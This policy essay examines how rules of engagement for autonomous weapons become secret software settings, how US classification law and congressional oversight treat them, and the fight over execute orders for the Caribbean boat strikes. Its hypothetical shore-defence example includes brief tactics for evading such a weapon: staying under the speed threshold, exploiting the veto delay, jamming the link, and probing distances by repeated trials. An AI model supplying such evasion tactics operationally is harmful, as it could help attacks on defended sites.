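# Secret rules of engagement in autonomous weapons and how outsiders can scrutinise them

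## How rules of engagement become secret settings

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that set when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. Most are written texts that people apply with judgement. An autonomous weapon can pick out and attack a target without further human command, so its software has to apply some of the rules. The software needs values, such as a list of target types, a boundary on a chart or a minimum score. Rules in this form are encoded ROE, and each value is a setting.

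Armed forces keep most of their rules of engagement secret, and usually the settings of their autonomous weapons too. This secrecy is a problem for anyone outside the chain of command who has to check the weapons, because two weapons operating under the same written rule can put very different numbers of civilians at risk if their settings differ. More of these weapons are probably coming. The Pentagon wants an Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

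### Who issues the rules

The United States has standing rules of engagement that apply to its forces abroad at all times. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issued the current public version as Instruction 3121.01B on 13 June 2005. Military lawyers were still using it when the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) printed unclassified extracts. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored 140-page copy of the whole instruction to John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an archive of government records. He had requested it fourteen months earlier.

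Under the instruction, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the Chairman publishes them to the forces. Commanders at every level then use numbered "supplemental measures" to set rules for their own missions. These rules must fit the law and the rules of the commanders above them. Measures 001 to 099 cover actions that need the Secretary's approval. Commanders can use measures 100 to 599 to limit the use of force themselves. A commander who restricts rules that the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary as soon as practicable. The US military therefore already must report some changes in its rules, but only up the chain of command.

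Most of the unclassified part concerns self-defence. A unit commander always has the right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). Under the instruction, "imminent" need not mean immediate. Once a proper authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack it without waiting for a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The standing rules are also permissive by design. Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or an approved measure restricts it. This is awkward for encoded ROE because, on a plain reading, the standing rules leave a weapon's minimum score to the commander if no measure addresses it.

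The law of armed conflict is the body of treaties and custom that binds every side in a war. It is public, and rules of engagement cannot permit anything it forbids. But the rules can be much stricter than the law, often for political reasons. A government might forbid attacks within ten miles of a neutral border, even though the law would allow some of them, to avoid drawing the neighbour into the war.

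Rules of engagement also differ from an execute order (EXORD), the US order that starts a particular military operation. An execute order may contain rules of engagement or only refer to them, so finding out what governed a strike may require the order, the standing rules and any supplemental measures. US law requires the Pentagon to give some execute orders to Congress.

Much of the vocabulary is public, and not only in the United States. Commander Alan Cole of the Royal Navy and his co-authors prepared a handbook at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo as a common reference for any nation to use in training or operations. The secret part is mostly which rules a state has chosen, and with what values.

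### From a sentence to six settings

A hypothetical shore-defence system guards a naval base against attack by small boats. Under its one-sentence written rule, the guard force may attack small boats that show hostile intent towards the base, and must take care to spare civilian vessels. An officer with binoculars could apply that rule immediately, but an engineer has to make at least six choices before loading it into a weapon.

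**Permitted target class.** Hostile intent is a judgement about what a crew means to do, but sensors measure length, speed, heading and shape. Engineers therefore pick stand-ins, such as open boats under 12 metres that head for the pier at more than 25 knots. These stand-ins can't capture hostile intent in every case. Under the sea and air chapters of the standing rules, commanders are to use their best judgement because "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent", and an encoded target class is such a list.

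The **identification score** is a number between 0 and 1 that the software computes for every boat it tracks, giving its confidence that the boat belongs to the permitted class. The minimum in this example is 0.95. If the software has learned from data, even its makers may struggle to explain why a given boat scored 0.96.

**Zone.** Someone draws a boundary on the chart, perhaps with hours of operation. Outside it the weapon does not fire, whatever the score.

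The instruction "Take care to spare civilian vessels" becomes a **protected distance** of 500 metres. The system blocks the attack if a ferry or a fishing pier is that close to the target. The distance depends partly on the warhead and the accuracy of the aim, and partly on a decision about how much danger to bystanders is acceptable. Someone who sees only the number cannot tell how much of it comes from each.

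**Operator veto time.** When a boat passes every test, the system alerts an operator and fires after 10 seconds unless the operator cancels.

**Behaviour when the link is lost.** If the weapon loses its connection to its operator, it holds fire. If an engineer changed this setting to "continue", the 10-second veto would still appear in the configuration, but nobody could use it while the link was down. Reading settings one at a time is therefore a poor way to judge them.

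Commanders will be able to adjust some of these values in the field. A setting's approved range is the range within which they may change it without higher approval. The weapon's fielded configuration is the set of values it is using at a given time, which can differ from the set a reviewer saw months earlier.

The *Operational Law Handbook* urges military lawyers to learn what weapons can and cannot do, and to use the same terms as the operators they advise. When rules of engagement are encoded in software, an engineer, quite possibly at a contractor, also helps decide what "hostile intent" and "take care" mean in practice.

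### One rule, two scores

The base in the example is on busy water, and the system tracks 20,000 civilian boats each month. With a minimum score of 0.95, 1 civilian boat in 10,000 is wrongly eligible for attack, and lowering the minimum to 0.85 raises that to 1 in 1,000.

| | Minimum score 0.95 | Minimum score 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian boats tracked each month | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share wrongly eligible for attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
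| Wrongly eligible each month | 2 | 20 |
| Wrongly eligible each year | 24 | 240 |
| Written rule | unchanged | unchanged |

Lowering the score by 0.10 multiplies the number of civilian boats at risk by ten. A reader could not work this out from the score alone. People have to measure the error rate, because it depends on how the software behaves in these waters with this traffic. A score of 0.95 therefore does not mean a 5% chance of error. A different harbour with more speedboats could have a different error rate at the same score.

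Lowering the required score from 0.95 to 0.85 also raises the share of eligible boats that are civilian. If one hostile boat comes each month and the system recognises it at either score, two of the three eligible boats are civilian at 0.95, compared with twenty of the twenty-one at 0.85.

The weapon will not necessarily attack an eligible boat. The boat may be outside the zone or too close to a ferry, and the operator has 10 seconds to cancel the attack. How reassuring this veto is depends on what the operator can see in 10 seconds, at night or in rain, and on how many false alarms came before.

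There can also be a good reason to choose 0.85. A real attacker in fog might score only 0.90, and a weapon set at 0.95 would let it reach the pier. The example includes no figure for missed attackers, which a reviewer would want before calling either setting wrong. US policy openly accepts this trade-off. Under its definition of failure, reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

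### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

That definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is the main US policy on such weapons. Its best-known requirement is that these weapons be designed so that the people who command or operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate" or "human judgment".

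The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper of 2018 that describes it as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. On this view, a commander who approves the shore-defence settings on Monday could already have exercised the judgment required for an attack on Thursday. If so, most of that judgment is contained in the settings, and an overseer who cannot see them cannot tell what the commander decided.

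Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The phrase usually means that a person selects each target. Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out a procedure for approving such weapons.

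The directive's definitions depend on details that look like settings. The shore-defence system would be semi-autonomous if the operator had to choose the boat and press a button before each shot. Because it fires if the operator does not respond within 10 seconds, it is an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". Choosing "small fast boats" as the permitted class does not change that, since under the directive a general class of targets is not a group that an operator has selected.

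A weapon's category determines who must approve it. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must give approval before formal development, and three must do so before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks by engaging "materiel" targets, roughly equipment rather than people. A programme office could argue that the shore-defence system fits this exemption. That argument is harder to defend when the target boats have crews, but the directive takes its definition of materiel from a separate Pentagon dictionary and does not discuss the people on board.

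A weapon that has passed senior review may not need another if its score threshold is lowered from 0.95 to 0.85. The directive requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval. It does not mention score thresholds, so the need for a new review depends on whether the officials who approved the weapon set a specific threshold or an approved range. If they approved "a system that engages hostile small boats", the change may well need no new review. Other checks would still apply, all of them internal. The directive requires suitable testing of changes made after a weapon's first operational tests, and commanders must use weapons in line with their testing and approval.

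A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so the 2023 wording may not be the version in force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This matters for encoded ROE because rules that cover only the drone or the gun could miss a minimum score set in a command network that feeds many weapons.

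### What is public about real weapons

The public can read the policy and the definitions, and knows that some defensive weapons have automatic modes. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which fires at incoming missiles, has had one for decades. Little else is public. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior US officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country had developed, or was developing, lethal autonomous weapons.

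It is also unclear how often the senior review has been used. Before the 2023 revision, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. Human Rights Watch (2023), which judged the new directive an inadequate response to the risks, reported that a defence official told a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. The absence of full reviews could mean, for example, that the US had no such weapons or that every one of them fell under an exemption, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

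Neither the directive nor the Congressional Research Service's primer gives a minimum score, veto time or protected distance for any actual weapon. Numbers like 0.95 and 500 metres therefore have to be invented, and there is no basis for treating them as typical.

### Why a setting can be more secret than its rule

To classify information is to formally mark it as secret. Executive Order 13526, which the Pentagon cited when it censored the standing rules, sets three levels based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning official work that requires that particular information. An office can therefore refuse to show a number marked Confidential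 to a reviewer with a Top Secret clearance.

Officials seldom decide from scratch how to classify each document. A programme normally has a classification guide, which sets the level and duration of classification for each kind of information, such as a detection range or radio frequency. People who write later documents copy these markings. Somebody may have set the classification level for a weapon's minimum score years ago, treating it as a technical parameter without thinking of it as a rule about whom to attack.

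Some programmes are part of a special access program, a US security category that limits access more tightly than ordinary classification. Only people specifically admitted to the program can read its material, and the Pentagon may tell fewer members of Congress about it.

The standing rules are already more secret where they are more specific. The main text and the general principles in Enclosure A are unclassified, partly so that US officers can use them to draft common rules with allies. An appendix with further guidance on self-defence is Confidential, and the chapters on sea and air operations are Secret. In the copy that the Department of Defense released, the sea chapter introduces its examples of hostile intent, but almost all of them are missing. One surviving fragment, about aircraft that can carry missiles, breaks off after "may display hostile intent when". The air chapter still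 lists reasons for caution, such as a crew in distress or a hijacking. Readers can see the general principle and the warnings, but not most of the conditions under which a commander might conclude that an attack is coming.

Settings are even more specific than rules, which makes them more useful to an enemy. An enemy gains little from learning that the base must take care to spare civilians, but if it learns that the protected distance is 500 metres, its crews know how close to stay to a ferry to avoid being fired on. If it learns that the weapon holds fire without a link, it knows to jam the link. A minimum score is less useful by itself, but an enemy that also had test results could work out how much disguise is enough.

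Classification procedures can also make a weapon's settings more secret than the written rules of engagement. A score or a detection range reveals how good the sensors are, so the weapon's own classification guide may put it at a higher level than the operation's rules. Officials can also classify a collection of information above the level of its parts, so a complete configuration file may be more highly classified than any single setting in it. If the weapon belongs to a special access program, its settings may be restricted to people cleared for that program, while the written rule they implement is classified only as Secret.

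A classification marking is evidence that somebody followed a classification guide, and weaker evidence that the information needs to be secret. In a memo on a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification, the Pentagon itself complained of "dysfunction" from outdated procedures, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

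### Seeing, understanding and acting

Scrutiny of encoded rules of engagement is meaningful when the overseer can see the settings, understand their effect and do something about them, but any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

To know what rules a weapon follows, outsiders need to see its fielded configuration. The written rule for the shore-defence system is the same before and after the change to 0.85, so a legislator who reads only that rule will miss the change. General questions about safeguards can miss it as well. A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a rushed rewrite of the directive would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked six questions, on matters such as protection against enemy manipulation, briefings for allies and staff assigned to civilian harm. The questions are sensible,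 but the Pentagon could answer them all in full without disclosing any setting's value.

To judge whether a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 is as small as it looks, an overseer needs the error rate at each score, the traffic in the area and some estimate of the attackers that the weapon would miss. The directive calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but it does not define "relevant personnel" or extend the phrase to a parliamentary committee or a court.

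To act, an overseer must be able to withhold approval or money, order a change, or at least take the matter to someone who can. The officials who conduct the senior review have that power, but they all work inside the Pentagon, and the working group that supports them admits only federal employees and serving members of the forces. A member of Congress who hears about the 0.85 in a closed briefing can do little about it if they may neither discuss it with colleagues nor hold anything up. Delay can also limit what an overseer can do. If they learn of the change after a year, about 240 civilian boats will already have been eligible for attack, instead of 24.

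## Deciding which settings need to be secret

Armed forces have a serious case for keeping a weapon's settings secret, based on four claims: an enemy who knows a setting can exploit it; the enemy cannot learn it by watching the weapon; a less precise disclosure would not be useful to the public; and overseers who saw the exact value would leak it. Even an official who trusted overseers completely could have good reason to keep the exact value from the public. These claims hold for only some settings, so it makes little sense to argue about the secrecy of encoded ROE as a whole.

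### What an enemy could do with a setting

The best-known examples of rules that may have helped the other side come from the Vietnam War. In *Vietnam Rules of Engagement Declassified*, Senator Barry Goldwater (1985) complained that US pilots could not attack a North Vietnamese fighter parked on a runway, a missile site under construction or a truck park just over 200 yards from a road. A driver who knew the 200-yard limit could have parked just beyond it to avoid attack. Goldwater blamed such restrictions for the outcome of the war. Drake reports in *Rules of Defeat*, a US Air Force thesis, that many American air commanders were convinced that rigid rules had prevented an aerial victory over North Vietnam.

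This is evidence that strict rules can help an enemy, but weaker evidence that disclosing those rules does, because the papers Goldwater obtained had been Top Secret.

Exact values would still help someone planning an attack on the naval base in the shore-defence example. A crew that knows the weapon targets boats faster than 25 knots can approach at 24. At 25 knots a boat covers about 130 metres in the 10-second veto period, so a crew that drifts in slowly and speeds up within that distance of the pier could reach it before the weapon fires. Knowing only that an operator has some chance to cancel would not help the crew plan.

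| Setting | What an attacker gains from the exact value | What officials could publish at little risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target class: open boats under 12 metres, over 25 knots | A speed or length that avoids attack | That the weapon attacks small, fast boats |
| Minimum score: 0.95 | How much disguise is enough, if the attacker also has test results | That a minimum exists, and who may lower it |
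| Zone | Where to wait in safety | A larger warning area |
| Protected distance: 500 metres | How close to stay to a ferry | That the weapon holds fire near civilian vessels |
| Veto time: 10 seconds | When to speed up | That an operator can cancel |
| Lost link: hold fire | Confirmation that jamming works | The rule itself |

Whether the rule for a lost link needs to be secret is debatable. Publishing it would invite jamming, but an attacker with a jammer would probably use it anyway. Secrecy protects the base only from an attacker who has a jammer but would not use it without knowing the rule. Publishing the rule would also tell the public that the weapon does not fire when its operator can no longer stop it, which may be the most important fact about the weapon.

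The zone is a difficult case because publishing it also protects civilians, such as fishing crews, who need to know which area to avoid. The base could announce a warning area somewhat larger than the real zone. This would keep the exact boundary secret, but crews would lose some fishing.

### What an enemy can learn by watching

Anyone who can test a weapon repeatedly can often find its limits. North Vietnamese drivers could have noticed that aircraft left certain truck parks alone without seeing a Top Secret document. Suppose an enemy knows only that a weapon's protected distance is between 0 and 1,000 metres. It sends a cheap uncrewed boat past a ferry at 500 metres, sees whether the weapon fires, and then tries the middle of whichever half remains. Each trial halves the range, so five trials narrow it to about 30 metres. This is easier against software than against human guards, because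 software applies the same number every time and other bases may have loaded the same configuration.

In practice the trials would be messier. The enemy sees only whether the weapon fired, and it might have held fire because rain lowered the target's score or because an operator vetoed the shot. Commanders can also change the distance setting from one trial to the next. A minimum score is especially hard to infer, since outsiders never see the scores. Nobody has been able to watch a weapon that has never fired in combat, so secrecy is probably most useful before a war and in its first days.

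### Whether a vaguer disclosure is worth having

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) argued that the space between full disclosure and total opacity is much larger than people commonly realise. In *The Transparency Tax*, Woods (2018) argued that the public can demand maximal transparency about a law's obligations. "Never fire without a link" is such an obligation, and it contains no number an enemy could exploit.

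Vague disclosures can also tell the public very little. The US government has published the basic legal framework for its drone strikes, including a standard of "near certainty" that no civilians will be hurt. Yet Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards* points out that the public could not find out how officials applied the law to particular facts. "Take care to spare civilian vessels" has the same fault, because the wording would stay the same however the minimum score changed.

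A vaguer disclosure is useful if it would have to change when the weapon became more dangerous. Instead of the minimum score, officials could publish a range for the number of civilian boats wrongly eligible for attack each year. A range of 10 to 50 covers the 24 boats expected at a minimum score of 0.95, and officials would have had to correct it when the number rose to 240. The range gives enemies a hint about how cautious the weapon is, and so how often it might miss a real attacker, but this is far less useful to them than the score.

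### Whether overseers would leak

Pozen gives the best reason to worry about leaks. Even if every overseer is honest, telling more people a secret means that more of them can disclose it, on purpose or by accident, and that outsiders have more conversations from which to piece it together.

But many people already know a weapon's settings, including engineers, testers, operators, commanders and probably a contractor's staff. A few cleared reviewers add little to the risk of a leak, and they can improve the decision a lot because they have a different job. Pozen gives the example of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome, since their main duty is to enforce the law. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* also argues for outside scrutiny of military AI, on the grounds that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink.

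Two historical cases offer some reassurance that overseers can keep rules of engagement secret. In 1972 a letter from an Air Force sergeant, Lonnie Franks, to his senator reached the Air Force leadership. Franks alleged that pilots at a base in Thailand regularly filed false reports of ground fire. *Examining the Lavelle Affair* recounts that an inspector general then found that General Lavelle had ordered 28 missions, with 147 sorties, that broke the rules of engagement. Although Goldwater detested the Vietnam rules, he asked several Secretaries of Defense to declassify them before he printed the 1985 papers. Two cases can't establish that overseers keep secrets, but they are evidence against assuming that they don't.

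Officials could limit the damage from a leak by giving each overseer only part of the information, but this would weaken oversight. After four US soldiers died in an ambush in Niger in 2017, senators complained that they had known little about the mission. Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues found in *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* that the executive had briefed different committees on different parts of the mission and that nobody in Congress could put them together. Similarly, if one committee knew the minimum score and another knew the harbour traffic, neither could work out how many civilian boats were at risk.

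### Deep and shallow secrets

In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished two kinds of secret. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding something from them, and deep if they don't know this. Pozen adapted the distinction to governments. He treats depth as a matter of degree, depending on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

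The Vietnam papers contain an example of a shallow secret. In a 1962 directive on aircraft restrictions, US commanders left out the rules for an air-defence training programme called Waterglass because of their classification, and noted the omission in the text. Anyone with a copy of the directive therefore knew that the rules existed and could ask for them.

In the shore-defence example, the minimum score is a shallow secret if the public knows the weapon has one. The change from 0.95 to 0.85 would probably be a deep secret, because no outsider would have a reason to ask about it that month. Pozen warns that depth depends on how broadly one describes the secret, and officials could use this to brush off complaints. They could say that rules of engagement are not a deep secret because everybody knows navies have them. It is more useful to ask whether an outsider could find out that a particular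 setting exists and that someone has changed it.

Deep secrecy makes records harder to request because people cannot easily ask for information they do not know exists, as Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) observes. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a person who wants an agency to review a secret document must describe it well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. The agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified.

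A shallow secret can still do harm. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall, has written about shallow secrets that conceal illegal or potentially illegal government conduct. The public could know for years that a weapon has a minimum score without knowing that the score it uses is indefensible.

### Whether encoded rules are law or plans

It matters whether encoded ROE are more like laws, which citizens of a democracy expect to be able to read, or like the plan for a particular raid, which nobody expects to read. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill uses "secret law" to mean classified or unpublished legal authorities that require compliance. The blog post *On Secret Law* (2016) quotes his test for whether something has the force of law. The test draws on Thomas Aquinas and H.L.A. Hart, who both tied law to obligation, and on Lon Fuller, who held that a legal system needs rules and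 fails if it has only one-off decisions.

Written rules of engagement pass this test fairly easily because they cover many situations and troops must obey them. Lavelle's missions led to falsified reports, which would have been pointless if the rules were only advice.

Settings are harder to classify as law or plans. While a minimum score is loaded, it applies to every boat, so it is as general as any rule, but it obliges nobody because software cannot disobey it. The approved range does oblige the commander. It is probably best seen as law, and the value the commander picks within it as closer to a plan.

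A commander's superiors could turn that value into law as well. Bob Litt, a lawyer for the US intelligence community, wrote in *Annexes to Intelligence Bills Are Not “Secret Law”* that the schedule of spending in an intelligence bill's secret annex has the status of public law because the Act incorporates it by reference, while the accompanying text expresses the views of Congress without the force of law. By analogy, an execute order that incorporated a specific configuration would give every value in it the force of the order.

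*Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards* objects that what people call secret law is often a public standard too broad to settle particular cases, so there may be no secret rule to publish. This is a good point about drone strikes that officials judge one at a time. It applies poorly to an autonomous weapon, because before the first boat arrives an engineer has to turn "take care" into a precise rule, such as a distance of 500 metres, and that rule is stored in a file.

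Rudesill accepts that some law will stay secret. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), he proposed that the government give public notice of new secret law, and that each such law expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years. *Secret Law* (2018) includes the similar principle that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. Four years is a long time for a weapon setting that a commander could change in an afternoon. Rudesill noted in Just Security that officials can change or cancel the executive branch's secret law at any time without public notice.

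Calling a value a plan also doesn't settle whether officials should hide it, because the danger to civilian boats is the same whatever lawyers call it.

### What the classification order forbids

Under Executive Order 13526, a US official may classify information only if it falls into a listed category, such as weapons systems or military plans, and only if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information must stay unclassified. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification across the US government.

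Officials must also mark which portions of a document are classified, so a configuration file need not be classified in full. They may classify a collection of unclassified items only if together the items reveal additional information that meets the standard for classification. A reviewer can therefore ask, for each setting, what damage would follow if an enemy knew its value. The need to hide the range of the weapon's sensors does not justify hiding the rule for what the weapon does when it loses its communications link.

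The order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. An officer who lowered the minimum score to 0.85 without the required approval, and then classified the log to hide the change, would breach the order. The breach would be difficult to prove because the ban depends on the officer's purpose. If the log also contained a score that deserved protection, the officer could give that as the reason for classifying it, and the violation would stay hidden.

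The remedies are slow and mostly internal. People with authorised access may challenge a classification, and the order protects them from retribution. In exceptional cases a senior official may release information that still qualifies for secrecy if the public interest outweighs the damage, but this is discretionary and no court can review it. Appeals go to an interagency panel, which had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. ISOO attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their deadlines.

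### Trade secrets as a second barrier

Declassifying a setting might not make it public, because a contractor may claim that part of it is a trade secret. The Pentagon has tried to exempt rules of engagement from US freedom-of-information law, which already has a separate exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The ban on classifying information to restrain competition does not prevent such claims, because a valid trade secret is protected even if it is unclassified.

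The claim is stronger for some settings than for others. The armed forces are responsible for choosing the protected distance, and a competitor would probably gain little from knowing it. The software that computes the identification score and the data used to train it could be very valuable to a competitor, but a reviewer needs to test that software to measure the error rate.

The best time to deal with this is before the purchase, when the government can write into the contract that cleared reviewers may test the software and must keep what they learn confidential. It will have much less leverage once the weapon is guarding the pier.

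### How long a rule stays dangerous

Officials who accept that a setting must be secret today still have to decide when to release it. The release of rules of engagement from the Vietnam War offers a rough test of how long to wait. The study that Goldwater printed on 6 March 1985 covered 1960 to 1965, so its newest rules were about twenty years old. But in June 1975, weeks after the war ended, he had put more recent rules into the Congressional Record, including some dated 1971.

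Many of the rules stopped being useful to an enemy much sooner. A November 1962 directive barred armed US Army helicopters in South Vietnam from firing first, but by February 1963 the Joint Chiefs had authorised helicopters to attack clearly identified Viet Cong forces that threatened them. Border limits changed just as quickly. In late 1962 US aircraft normally had to stay three miles from Cambodia by day, but on 25 January 1963 a commander set limits of five miles by day and ten by night for one group of aircraft.

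Formal declassification took much longer. The cover of *Rules of Engagement, November 1969* (1973), a study by the US Pacific Air Forces, is marked for automatic downgrading every two years. Goldwater had substantial parts of the study printed in March 1985, but the Air Force's declassification stamp on a surviving copy cites an executive order from 1995.

This is an imperfect test. The war was over by the time Goldwater printed any of the rules, so the lack of obvious harm is weak evidence of what releasing them in 1968 would have done. Encoded rules may also stay sensitive for longer than written ones, because an engineer can copy a threshold from one version of a weapon into the next. Executive Order 13526 lets agency heads keep information secret beyond 25 years if its release would clearly impair state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system, or reveal parts of old war plans that survive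 in current ones. Other settings will become obsolete quickly. A minimum score of 0.95, for example, loses its meaning when engineers retrain the software, because the new version may give the same boat a different score.

The order lets officials tie declassification to a date or an event. If they cannot settle on an earlier date or event, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25. For a minimum score, a sensible event would be the retirement of the last weapon running the same version of the software.

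## What a legislature can demand, and how it is refused

Some legislators are allowed to read rules of engagement while they are still secret. In the United States, four committees of Congress have a legal right to see execute orders. Two senators tried to use that right in September 2025, after the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean. The resulting dispute is probably the best public test of what Congress gets when it asks for the orders behind a use of force. It is not about encoded rules of engagement, however, because people ordered those attacks.

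### Who in Congress may see what

Members of Congress are eligible to see classified information by virtue of their office, without a security clearance, although in practice the executive branch decides what to show them. Their staff, like anyone else, must have both a clearance and a need to know.

Most rights to military secrets belong to committees, not to individual members. In US law, the "congressional defense committees" are the armed services and appropriations committees of the Senate and the House. The armed services committees write the annual defence policy act, and the appropriations committees provide the money. A senator who sits on none of the four can write to the Pentagon, as Gallego did about the autonomous weapons directive, but has no rights under the execute-order laws.

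Legislators have even less access to special access programs. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, the Pentagon reports on these programs to the defence committees every year and must normally give them 30 days' notice before it starts a new one. The Secretary of Defense can leave a program out of the yearly report if including it would harm national security, and then only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee receive the information. If the shore-defence weapon belonged to such a program, most of the members who vote on its budget might not know that it existed, and the few who did would have hardly anyone to ask what a minimum score of 0.85 means.

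### Two laws on execute orders

Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, summarised both execute-order laws in a letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth on 23 September 2025.

Under section 1744 of the US defence act for fiscal 2020, as Reed and Wicker (2025) describe it, the chair or senior minority member of a congressional defence committee can ask in writing to review execute orders approved by the Secretary of Defense or the commander of a combatant command. Combatant commands are the large headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. The Pentagon must provide for the review within 30 days of receiving the request. It must also send a quarterly report that identifies and summarises every such order in effect.

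Section 1067 of the fiscal 2025 act requires the Secretary to give the four committees a copy of each new or revised execute order that the military issues at the direction of the President or the Secretary. The Secretary must do this within 15 days, whether or not the committees ask for the order.

A copy is more useful than a review, because staff can keep it and compare it with the next version. But section 1067 does not cover orders that combatant commanders issue on their own authority. A committee has to ask for those orders, so it has to know that they exist. It would learn this from the quarterly report. Without the report, such an order could be a deep secret even from the committees with a right to read it.

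Only the chair and senior minority member of each of the four committees, eight people in all, can demand a review under section 1744. Four of them always belong to the minority party, which matters most when one party holds both Congress and the White House.

### What the senators asked for, and what they got

The first boat strike came on 2 September 2025. According to Defense News, by 16 June 2026 the US military had disclosed 64 strikes on vessels it alleged were carrying drugs, and had killed at least 191 people. In one September attack, US forces struck a boat a second time and killed survivors of the first hit.

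In their letter, Wicker and Reed asked for every execute order underlying the military's activities against drug cartels. They named 11 committee staff with suitable clearances to read the orders, so the Pentagon could not easily reply that nobody was cleared. They also said the Pentagon had not complied with its duty to send quarterly reports, which are supposed to list every execute order in effect, including those unrelated to the cartels.

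The Pentagon was late. If the President or the Secretary directed the order behind the first strike, it should have given the committees a copy by 17 September, six days before the senators wrote. The 30 days for a review ended around 23 October.

On 6 October the two senators wrote again, asking for any written opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on the legal basis for the strikes. They also asked for a complete list of the groups that the President had determined US forces may use lethal force against. Such a list is a written equivalent of a weapon's permitted target class, and Congress did not have it. When the Senate Armed Services Committee published both letters at the end of October, it reported that the Pentagon had submitted none of the documents.

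Hegseth refused to release footage of the September attack on the survivors to the public, but eventually let members of the House and Senate armed services committees watch it, as Defense News reported. The viewing gave members less than a copy would have, and it did not settle the legal dispute. Wicker concluded that there was "no evidence of war crimes" in the strike on the survivors, while Democrats and human rights organisations have argued that the campaign breaks international law, according to The Washington Times (2026). Readers who have seen neither the full video nor the orders have no good way to judge who is right.

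The public record does not show whether the committees ever received the execute orders themselves. In June 2026, however, the Senate committee wrote a bill that would withhold money until the Secretary complied with section 1067 and handed over unedited video of the strikes. The committee presumably thought the Pentagon was not yet complying.

### Holding back the travel money

When the Pentagon ignores a deadline, nothing happens automatically. A committee can issue a subpoena, and its chamber can vote to hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which works for the President, decides whether to prosecute. A lawsuit can take years. The House sued in 2012 for documents about Fast and Furious, a botched gun-tracking operation, and settled in 2019. Senators can also delay the President's nominees. The remaining tool is Congress's control over funding, which it used here.

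Reed and Wicker pointed out in their letter that the Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2026 would stop the Office of the Secretary of Defense from spending more than 75% of its authorised funds until the Pentagon complied with section 1744. The act that became law in December 2025 contained a milder penalty. According to The Washington Times, the Pentagon could either hand over the strike videos and reveal the specific order behind the attacks, or lose a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget. A department that cares enough about keeping a secret can accept the cut.

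In June 2026 the Senate committee tried a higher price. Some accounts of this provision confuse the share that it would free with the share that it would withhold. Under section 354, according to the text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Secretary's office could spend no more than 25% of its travel money for fiscal 2027, so the other 75% would be frozen. To release it, the Secretary would have to do seven things:

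- comply with section 1067, the law on copies of execute orders;
- submit the procedures for notifying Congress of sensitive activities;
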